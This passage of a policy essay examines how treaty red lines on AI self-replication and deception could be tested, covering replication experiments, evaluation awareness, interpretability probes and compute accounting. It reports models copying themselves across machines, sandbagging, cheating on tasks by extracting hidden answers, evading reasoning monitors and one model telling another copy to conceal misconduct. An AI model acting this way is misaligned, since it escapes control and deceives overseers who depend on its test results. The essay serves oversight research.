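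Company safety frameworks do not settle the definitions, though campaigners have offered them as a first draft. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks and gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Replication has also become less important as a threshold. Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

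### The claim that models had already crossed the line

In December 2024, the same group at Fudan University in Shanghai made the boldest claim, in a paper titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They tested two models that anyone could download, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. OpenAI and Google had recently given stronger models of their own the lowest risk rating for self-replication. The researchers used scaffolding that made each model plan several steps ahead, told it to replicate itself on the local device and did not intervene. Each model had ten attempts.

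Qwen produced a working copy nine times and Llama five times, and neither refused. In three attempts Llama failed to identify what was required, and sometimes it started a dummy server in place of the missing model. In another failed attempt, a system shut down its own model after identifying it as a possible obstacle to the copy. Copies also made further copies when instructed to.

The result is real, but it relies on a narrow definition of self-replication. The files were already on the machine, the chips were available, and nobody tried to stop the copying. Most of the work took place on a single isolated computer, after early trials between two machines on a local network. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that others had described a harder task, in which the system earns money and rents its own hardware, and left it to later research.

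Whether the models crossed the red line depends on what it prohibits. If it prohibits the ability to self-replicate, both had already crossed it when their developers released them. If it prohibits only unauthorised copying, neither crossed it, because the researchers had told them to copy themselves.

Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty about the rates. The 95% confidence interval for nine successes in ten runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, and the interval for five in ten runs from about 19% to 81%. These ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that Qwen was better at self-replicating than Llama.

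In the follow-up, Pan and colleagues tried 32 systems, again with ten attempts each, and reported that 11 could replicate. They chose downloadable models because a copy of a system built on a closed model, such as OpenAI's o1, would still send every question to OpenAI's servers and stop working if OpenAI switched them off. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. The 14-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded once in ten attempts, so one success was evidently enough to count a system among the 11.

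### The task in pieces

The UK AI Security Institute published a different kind of test, RepliBench, in April 2025. It splits replication into 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy of the model on it, and keeping that copy running. Some tasks involve passing the identity checks that financial services run on new customers, or buying computing time from a cloud provider. Testers score each task separately.

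On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models had passed 60%. The UK AI Security Institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, getting money and computing power, but struggled to set up a copy on the new machine and keep their access to it.

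The Fudan group and the institute reached different verdicts largely because they tested different parts of the problem. The Fudan models started with access to their own files and a machine ready to receive them, and then had to carry out the whole copying process. RepliBench covers the obstacles that the Fudan set-up removed, but it doesn't require a model to overcome them all in a single run. Pan and colleagues also blamed company testers for the low scores, saying the testers had published too little about their scaffolding for anyone to repeat their work. They added that some company tasks only required a model to install a different model, which could not have replicated further.

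Scoring rules can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but their measure counts a task as done if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them would score about 52%, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52.

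### Putting the pieces together

Air and colleagues work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In May 2026 they reported what they believe is the first demonstration of a model breaking into another computer and installing a working copy of itself there, in one continuous run. Each target was deliberately given one security flaw and no defences, and the instructions told the model what to do. Closed models cannot reach their own weights, so the ones tested had to install a downloadable Qwen model instead.

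| Model | Released | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

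The last column, recalculated from their counts, gives a much lower figure for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. The headline figure is the better measure of capability, since a refusal is weak evidence of what the model could have done. The lower figure is at least as relevant to how the product would behave for customers.

The pace of improvement matters as much as the level. Anthropic's models went from 16% to 81% in three months, and OpenAI's went from 0% to 33% in four. If a treaty body had tested GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and recorded no successful self-replication, that result would have been badly out of date by March. Both companies have released newer models since.

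A smaller downloadable model, Qwen3.6-27B, matched GPT-5.4's 33% while copying itself. Given one instruction on a rented machine in Canada, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had set up every target and stopped the experiment after the third copy.

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, a study from November, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 29 kinds of test on 13 recent models. One kind covers self-replication, with 35 items that break it into parts such as finding files and copying them between machines. They average the scores and don't publish a separate replication rate, so the study can't be used to update the institute's figure or Palisade's.

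Huang and colleagues multiplied three scores, for bad motives, dangerous capability and evading monitors, and the product correlated strongly (0.84) with how often each model misbehaved undetected in simulations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. A red line based on capability alone would apply equally to both. Supporters of such a line can answer that motives are easier to change than abilities. Huang and colleagues cut one model's failure rate from 32% to 25% with modest extra training, and somebody else could presumably train a model to behave worse.

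### Five steps in a row

A model's average score on separate tasks is a poor guide to whether it can complete the whole sequence. Suppose replication takes five steps and success at each is independent of the others. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each step completes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, while one that succeeds 60% of the time does so with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A model that averages "over 60%" on separate tasks could therefore still fail to replicate nearly every time.

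A model is much more likely to succeed if it can try again after a failure. A step that works 60% of the time on a single try works about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) with up to three tries.

| Success at each try | One try per step | Up to three tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 99.5% |
| 60% | 8% | 72% |

Which column applies depends on real conditions. A model can retry a failed installation any number of times, but a failed identity check may alert the bank. This is one reason to take seriously the institute's caveat about staying unnoticed.

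The calculation also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If a model fails different steps for the same reason, its failures will cluster in the same runs, and it could complete the whole chain as often as it completes the hardest step, which would be 60% in the example rather than 8%. Errors can also carry over from one step to the next and lower the success rate. In Palisade's tests, the larger Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but it located the model files in only 26% and ended with a working copy in 19%. Most of the drop came when one AI agent handed the job over to another. A test that scores each task separately, from a fresh start, would miss such failures.

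### When nothing happens

Safety claims often rest on a model failing every attempt. If the true success rate is *r* and attempts are independent, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A system that fails all 10 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 failures, that ceiling falls to about 3%. Ten failures are weak evidence of inability. Any of the 21 systems that the Fudan group did not count as replicators could have a success rate of one in ten, because such a system fails all ten attempts about 35% of the time. GPT-5.1's 85 failures are much better evidence, with a ceiling of about 3.5%, but only for that task and scaffolding.

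A low success rate can still be dangerous. In Palisade's chain experiments, the success rate was 6% by the third round of copying. At that rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce another, and software can make that many quickly if nobody stops it.

### What a treaty would have to specify

The sentence in the Global Call is not detailed enough for inspectors to apply as a red line, and the published tests show how many choices it leaves open.

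| Term | What negotiators would have to settle | How existing tests differ |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether a running copy is enough, or whether the model must also get money and machines and stay running | The Fudan tests needed a running copy on an accessible machine. RepliBench adds money, computing power and persistence as separate tasks. Palisade's tests needed a break-in and a copy in one run |
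| Trials | How many attempts, and whether refusals count as failures | Ten attempts per model at Fudan and ten per task at the institute. Palisade made 36 to 127 runs per closed model and left refusals out |
| Tools and effort | What scaffolding and time the model gets, and how long testers may spend improving the set-up | Fudan allowed the largest models two hours per attempt. Palisade tried 22 versions of the instructions |
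| Pass mark | What success rate counts as having the ability | One success in ten was enough at Fudan. The institute reports a trend and names no pass mark |

The number of trials is the easiest to fix. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 5%, testers need 59 attempts without a success. But a model with a true rate of 2%, which is within the limit, would succeed at least once in 59 attempts about 70% of the time, and its owner would be falsely accused of a breach. A better rule might allow up to eight successes in 300 attempts. A model with a 5% rate would then pass about 3% of the time, and a model with a 2% rate would fail about 15% of the time. Negotiators would still have to choose between missed violations and false accusations, as they did over seismic inspections in 1963. At two hours an attempt, the 300 runs would take 600 hours of machine time, which is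 not much for a frontier developer.

The right tools and effort for a test are harder to settle, because nobody knows when testers have tried hard enough. The UK institute spent two weeks improving the scaffolding for a leading model on its hacking tasks and raised the model's score by nearly ten percentage points. The institute accepts that its tests may generally understate what models can do. A treaty could cap the testers' effort to make results comparable, but a criminal or a rival state would not keep to the cap. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

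Tests need a separate rule for refusals because training a model to refuse is the obvious way for a developer to pass. Removing the ability itself looks difficult. Huang and colleagues did not try because, they said, current methods cannot remove one skill without making a model less useful in general. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that a system that writes better code might also write the code to replicate itself. Both work at CeSIA, one of the organisations behind the Call, so campaigners are aware of the link. Pan and colleagues recommended training models to refuse instructions to replicate, which is a sensible safeguard. But anyone who holds the weights can cheaply train the refusals away, according to the institute, so a test of capability would have to use a version of the model without them.

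### What an outsider could see, and whether a test can be the definition

An inspector outside the building would have seen nothing of the Fudan experiments, which ran on an isolated machine. When a model tries to spread, some steps on the institute's list leave records with other organizations, such as a bank's file on each identity check or a cloud company's record of who rented which machine. But those records look much like any other customer's. In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded its weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Thousands of legitimate users make such downloads every day.

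Timing would also be a problem. In the chain across three continents, each copy took less than an hour. Cloud companies and the owners of the target machines might notice in time to act, but a treaty body that waited for governments to report would learn of the copying only afterwards. Learning afterwards would still be enough to establish a breach of a rule against unauthorised copying.

Supporters of a capability line have a good reply to the complaint that nobody can define self-replication. The parties could agree on a standard test and count any model that passes as having the ability. Treaties have relied on similar conventions, such as lists of chemicals. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier edition of the report with the agent that duplicates its service, already proposes a safety score of 0.4 as an early-warning threshold. A number like that would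 settle most arguments about whether a declared model is over the line.

It would also have put several models over the line at once. The same 2025 report lists Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, both free to download, as already below 0.4. No government can recall a file that people around the world have saved, so the parties would have to set the line above whatever downloadable models could do on the day of signing. They would then renegotiate the test every year, and the line would gradually rise with the technology unless they agreed on a point at which it stopped.

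The choice of test would matter too. Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 40% of attempts in the 2025 report's test, while Air and colleagues cite a rate of 70% in the Fudan test. The Fudan test had ten attempts, so chance alone could explain the gap, but the model would have crossed a 50% threshold in the Fudan test and not in the 2025 report's.

Another question is whether to publish the test. Palisade has released its code, so any government could repeat the work, but any developer could also train a model to fail that particular exercise. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but a state can hardly accept a definition it isn't allowed to read. An AI treaty could follow the example of examination boards, which publish the syllabus and marking scheme but keep the questions secret until the day of the exam. The treaty's text would set out the type of task,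 the number of attempts and the pass mark, and the individual exercises would stay in a sealed pool. The United States and China would first have to agree on who keeps the pool.

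## What tests of deception can and cannot show

Testers can check for self-replication by looking for a running copy of the model, but a ban on deception gives them nothing as concrete to look for. Under the red line that IDAIS proposed in Beijing, no system should be able to consistently cause "its designers or regulators to misunderstand" its chances of crossing the other lines. Passing an inspection doesn't show that a model complies with this rule, because a model that can consistently fool inspectors should pass too.

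Once regulators catch a model misleading them, they no longer misunderstand it, so its developer could argue that it can't mislead them "consistently". This argument is legalistic, since a model might fool inspectors for a year before one of them noticed. Still, it shows a limit of these tests, which is that the clearest evidence of deception will come from models that are bad at it.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 models are honest, 10 are clumsy deceivers and 10 are skilled deceivers. An inspection catches six of the clumsy deceivers and passes the other 94 models. About 85% of the models that pass are honest, up from 80% before the inspection, so a pass is weak evidence of honesty. But the share of skilled deceivers also rises, from 10% to 10.6%, because the inspection removed only clumsy ones.

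### What counts as deception

Researchers disagree about what counts as deception by a model. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field led from Peking University, sorts the existing definitions into four families. Andrew Yao, who signed the Beijing statement, is one of the review's senior advisers.

| Definition | What makes it deception | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
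| Semantic | The model states something false | It includes honest mistakes and misses true statements that mislead |
| Intentional | The model means to make someone believe a falsehood | Nobody can confirm that a model's written reasoning expresses a real intention |
| Game-theoretic | Misleading a less informed opponent is the model's best strategy | It assumes a fully rational model and overlooks accidents of training |
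| Functional | The model's signals lead someone to act on a false belief in a way that benefits the model | It copes less well with deception that adapts over a long exchange |

Chen and colleagues build on the functional definition. They count a model's signal as deception if someone forms a belief from it and acts reasonably on that belief, the action benefits or could benefit the model, and the belief differs from what the model believes. They aim to leave out intention and study measurable causes and effects.

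Tests of deception only partly succeed, because testers still have to know what the model believes, which is close to the question they started with. They also have to decide what counts as a benefit to a piece of software. Chen and colleagues suggest continued use and positive evaluations.

Chen and colleagues' approach works better for separating deception from hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. A model that invents a citation because it lacks the real one has made a mistake. They would treat the invention as deception if it became more likely as the benefit to the model grew, recurred in similar situations, and demonstrably changed what people did. Testers can check for these signs by varying the situation, without settling whether the model has intentions.

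The most troublesome form of deception for a treaty is deliberately underperforming on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that could copy itself but failed the self-replication test on purpose would cross the red line on deception and hide that it had also crossed the one on self-replication.

IDAIS's wording requires only that a system cause a misunderstanding, not that it intend to or benefit from doing so. This avoids the hardest question, whether the system meant to deceive. Read literally, though, the wording would also count as deceptive any model that testers underrated because their own tools or instructions fell short.

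### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which examines AI models for scheming, and OpenAI studied it in a joint paper in September 2025. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) returns to their experiment in more detail.

Researchers gave alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, to versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The versions came from part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers, and had not yet had any safety training. Over that part of training, the share of samples in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. On tests of engineering skill, the rate stayed at zero.

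The figure has several limits:

- It counts only what the model wrote down.
- When researchers asked the model outright to tell tests from real use, it did not get significantly better during this training. It may have become readier to mention tests without becoming better at spotting them.
- Misconduct did not clearly fall. In a test that tempted the model to falsify its answers to a safety board, it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.
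- Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied one training run in depth, though they say that newer runs show a similar rise in reasoning about grading and oversight.

The same model's later results are harder to interpret. Between the end of that training and release, reasoning about oversight in a test on falsifying logs fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its other reasons. In a test of sandbagging, misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period.

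Results from 2026 give more cause to distrust what models write. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the rate at which they raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An inspector who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

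The rate at which models say they are being tested doesn't always fall. Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. It also reported that Mythos 5, another model from June, had significant awareness of being tested that was "not always verbalized".

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use by showing them transcripts of both. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because Li and colleagues asked the models outright whether each transcript came from a test, they treat the result as an upper limit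 on what a model would notice by itself. They also had to assume that models answer honestly, which they say nobody has tested and which is an uncomfortable assumption to rely on when enforcing a rule against dishonesty.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that starting each prompt with a note saying it was part of an evaluation sharply reduced the measured bias in almost all models. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Opus 4.6, it saw modest increases in some misconduct, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

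Other researchers found much smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only a weak link in open models between noticing a test and acting on it, though most of its evidence on behaviour comes from one model. An inspector therefore can't assume either way whether a model that notices a test will behave better, and would have to check each model.

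### What a low score can hide

The effect on a test result is simple to write down. Let *q* be the share of tests that a model notices, *a* its rate of misconduct when it notices, and *b* its rate when it does not. The rate that testers measure, *m*, is a weighted average:

*m* = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations, notices 90% of tests, and always behaves well when it notices. If it treats the other 10% of tests as real, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%. They need to know the real rate, *b*, but can measure only the test rate, *m*, and models with many different values of *b* can have the same *m*. In each row below, the model behaves perfectly whenever it notices a test.

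| Tests the model notices | Misconduct when it doesn't notice | Rate testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.5% |

Running the test more often reduces the sampling problem described for self-replication by making the 0.5% estimate more precise, but it doesn't show which row of the table applies. Tests can also overestimate how often a model misbehaves. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a test because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. If a model notices 90% of tests, and misbehaves in 10% of those and 1% of the rest, testers will measure a rate of 9.1% when the real rate is 1%.

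Discarding every run in which a model writes that it is being tested may barely correct the measured rate of misbehavior, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't notice the test and never when it does. In 1,000 runs, it notices the test in 900 but mentions it in only 100, and it misbehaves in five of the 100 runs where it notices nothing. Discarding the 100 runs that mention the test leaves five cases in 900, which raises the measured rate from 0.5% to 0.56%, still far below 5%.

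The distortion depends heavily on *q*. If 45.5% is a fair estimate of *q* for Opus 4.6, a real rate of 5% would appear in tests as about 2.7%, an error regulators could tolerate. The formula also assumes that unnoticed tests resemble real use. They may instead be the tests that offer the least temptation to misbehave, in which case even *b* would understate the real rate.

Low rates of misconduct in a test may be weak evidence of a model's alignment if the model recognises the test, a problem that arose with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, was much more cautious about its own tests. According to the AI newsletter Transformer,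 Apollo said Astra recognised the tests so often that low rates of misconduct "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The trade site Forkast reports that Astra showed test awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples when it reasoned at length.

That figure alone could not explain OpenAI's result. If Astra had noticed 41% of OpenAI's tests and otherwise behaved as badly as Sol, it would have scored about 28%. So either Astra behaves better than Sol, or it noticed far more tests than it mentioned, or both. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caveat in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

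METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, had raised this concern in June in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found Sol's faults fairly overt, which it considered somewhat reassuring because a developer that catches small faults would probably catch worse ones. But METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

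### One model, three scores

The same evaluation reveals a problem for any red line expressed as a number. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon varied enormously depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts. The table compares the estimates with an invented treaty limit of 48 hours.

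| How testers score detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a 48-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but far from certain |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Above |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a reasonable defence. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for measuring useful work, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task. In a treaty, however, the rule would make a model look safer the more it cheated, because cheating lowers its score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under this rule. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do, although an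 inspector might fairly worry about a model that can find hidden answers. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated removes several of the long tasks that are most useful for assessing a strong model.

Negotiators could agree on one of the rules in advance, but all three count undetected cheating as success, so the score would still depend on how well the testers detected cheating. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That seems sensible, but a government accused of breaching a treaty would be unlikely to accept it without argument.

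### Reading a model's internal workings

Campaigners can reply that inspectors needn't rely on behaviour, because a probe, a simple statistical classifier, can search the record of a model's calculations for signs that the model has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tried this on six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each model, a probe at the best layer of the network distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. Models therefore seem to contain information that doesn't appear in their answers.

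But it is easier to tell test prompts from ordinary ones than to establish whether a model took a particular prompt for a test. To check methods for the harder task, researchers need to know what the model believed. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign in its reply whenever it believed it was in a test, and to say nothing about tests in its reasoning. They then tested whether three existing methods could predict the sign from the model's internal state before the sign appeared. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each method on four sets of prompts.

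| Method | Real chats | Reasoning puzzles | Test-awareness set 1 | Test-awareness set 2 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens, which translates internal states into likely words | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation Oracle, a second model that answers questions about the first | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

On the last set, none of the methods did measurably better than guessing. The reported numbers are also somewhat inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of several versions after seeing the results. The methods' success on the puzzles is doubtful too, because the first word of the prompt almost gave the answer away. Donnelly and colleagues call their set-up an easy case, in which the model relies on conspicuous cues. However, they tested only one model with one training recipe, and its section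 sign was much more closely associated with exam-style questions than with prompts that had a suspicious purpose. Future methods may do better, but an inspector couldn't base an accusation on the current ones.

Inspectors can also intervene inside the model, as Anthropic did when it suppressed test awareness and watched for changes in behaviour. This gives them a rough idea of how much a clean score depends on the model noticing the test. But the method isn't dependable either. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya pushed o3's internal state towards "test" or "real use", the results were mixed, and in some tests a push in either direction removed the misconduct.

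Anthropic also used internal readings to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was aware it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's system card. The summary treats behaviour in the other 71% as more reliable. That is reasonable if the readings sort the transcripts correctly, but the experiment by Donnelly and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do.

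All these methods need access to a model's internal calculations, which outside testers usually don't get, so Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to work without it. A foreign inspector using these methods would have to ask a laboratory for access to its most sensitive asset.

### Monitoring models in real use

Another response is to monitor models in real use, where there is no test to notice. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models inside the company with revealing incidents, including attempts by Sol to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers of OpenAI's traffic confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Those rates are far below the ones in alignment tests,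 but the comparison is loose because the models and measures differ.

Monitoring can underestimate misconduct, as testing can, because it counts only the cases that monitors catch. If they caught one case in ten, a real rate of 5% would appear as 0.5%. This matches the figure from the test that the model recognised 90% of the time, so both methods could give the same result and be too low by a factor of ten. Even in real use, a model that correctly believes its developer is watching may behave well for that reason, but a capability red line would still apply to what it could do unwatched.

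Monitors have relied heavily on models' written reasoning, which is becoming a worse source of evidence. OpenAI says that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in such tests Astra sometimes underperformed on purpose without being detected. OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Monitoring based only on actions reportedly worked better on Astra than on Sol, which is encouraging for a regulator who cares about conduct but helps less with a model that hasn't acted yet.

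### Making developers prove it

IDAIS says that "the onus should be on developers" to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. This addresses the logical problem better than any test does. If regulators have to prove a breach, every ambiguous result favours the developer, and a skilled deceiver produces only ambiguous results. If developers have to prove safety instead, doubt counts against release.

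But it creates no new evidence. Evaluations have the weaknesses already described, and campaigners concede that today's developers probably could not prove compliance. A regulator would therefore have to either block every frontier model or accept the same tests as before.

Something close to a strict case has already happened. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Under the Beijing scheme, a developer without an assessment would have had to withhold the model or find other proof. Apollo's verdict did not prevent Astra's release.

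The burden could also encourage developers to train models not to mention tests, since that would be the easiest way to pass if any mention counted as a failure. Regulators would then know less than before. METR praised OpenAI for not training against its models' written reasoning, and a treaty would need to protect that practice. A treaty would also need evaluators who can publish freely. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

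A more modest duty might be workable. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how easily a model recognises each test alongside its score. Since *a* cannot be less than zero, the formula then gives an upper limit on the rate in unnoticed tests:

*b* ≤ *m* / (1 − *q*)

If a model has a measured deception rate of 0.5% and notices 45.5% of tests, its rate when it doesn't notice is at most about 0.9%. If it notices 90% of tests, the upper bound is 5%. Regulators could require this bound to be below an agreed limit, which would give developers a reason to build more realistic tests that models notice less often. But the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of *q*, the share of tests the model notices, which currently comes either from asking the model or from internal readings that Donnelly and colleagues found unreliable.

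## Verifying computing power, records and test results in place of capabilities

Critics and campaigners agree that nobody can see an AI capability from outside. The most constructive answer to the critics is a treaty under which states would limit or record things that inspectors can observe, such as the chips that train a model, the logs of what those chips did, and the results of tests the parties agreed on beforehand. Each of these is a measurable proxy for the capabilities people fear.

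*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But Brundage and co-authors from more than two dozen organisations (2026) conclude that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

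### What a large training run leaves behind

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running together, often for months. The chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, so they need very fast links to one another. They also need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. Few companies can make these chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

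Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. If an H100, the Nvidia chip that specialists use as a standard unit, does roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, then 2,000 H100s running for two months do about 10²⁵ FLOP. They draw nearly three megawatts, including servers and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw as much power as 100,000 American homes.

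No such quantity rises when a model becomes able to deceive people or copy itself. Harack and colleagues focus on chips because computing power is physical, so it is easier to control verifiably than the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms.

But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Ben Harack works, points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the inspector's job into four parts:

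- checking that declared models and their outputs came from the declared data, code and chips
- checking that declared models have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable test result
- accounting for the use of all known AI data centres
- making sure that nobody has hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to break the rules.

A capability red line depends mainly on the second part. The others, which cover chips and records, help to show that testers have examined the right model and that no other model exists.

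### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could verify where chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a test result is authentic. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

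Governments could start verifying the first claim immediately, if the host country let inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. A less intrusive method would estimate each chip's location from the time it takes to exchange signals with servers around the world. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip is at most 600 kilometres from a server that receives its reply within four milliseconds of sending a request. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect this method to need better chip security.

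One proposal is to track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training will allow many data centres to act as one. The method still needs a reliable starting count, which is a problem for chips that developers and dealers bought before tracking began.

### Accounting for chip time

For the second claim, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, verifiers check it, and the operator then shows that too little unexplained time remains for a violation.

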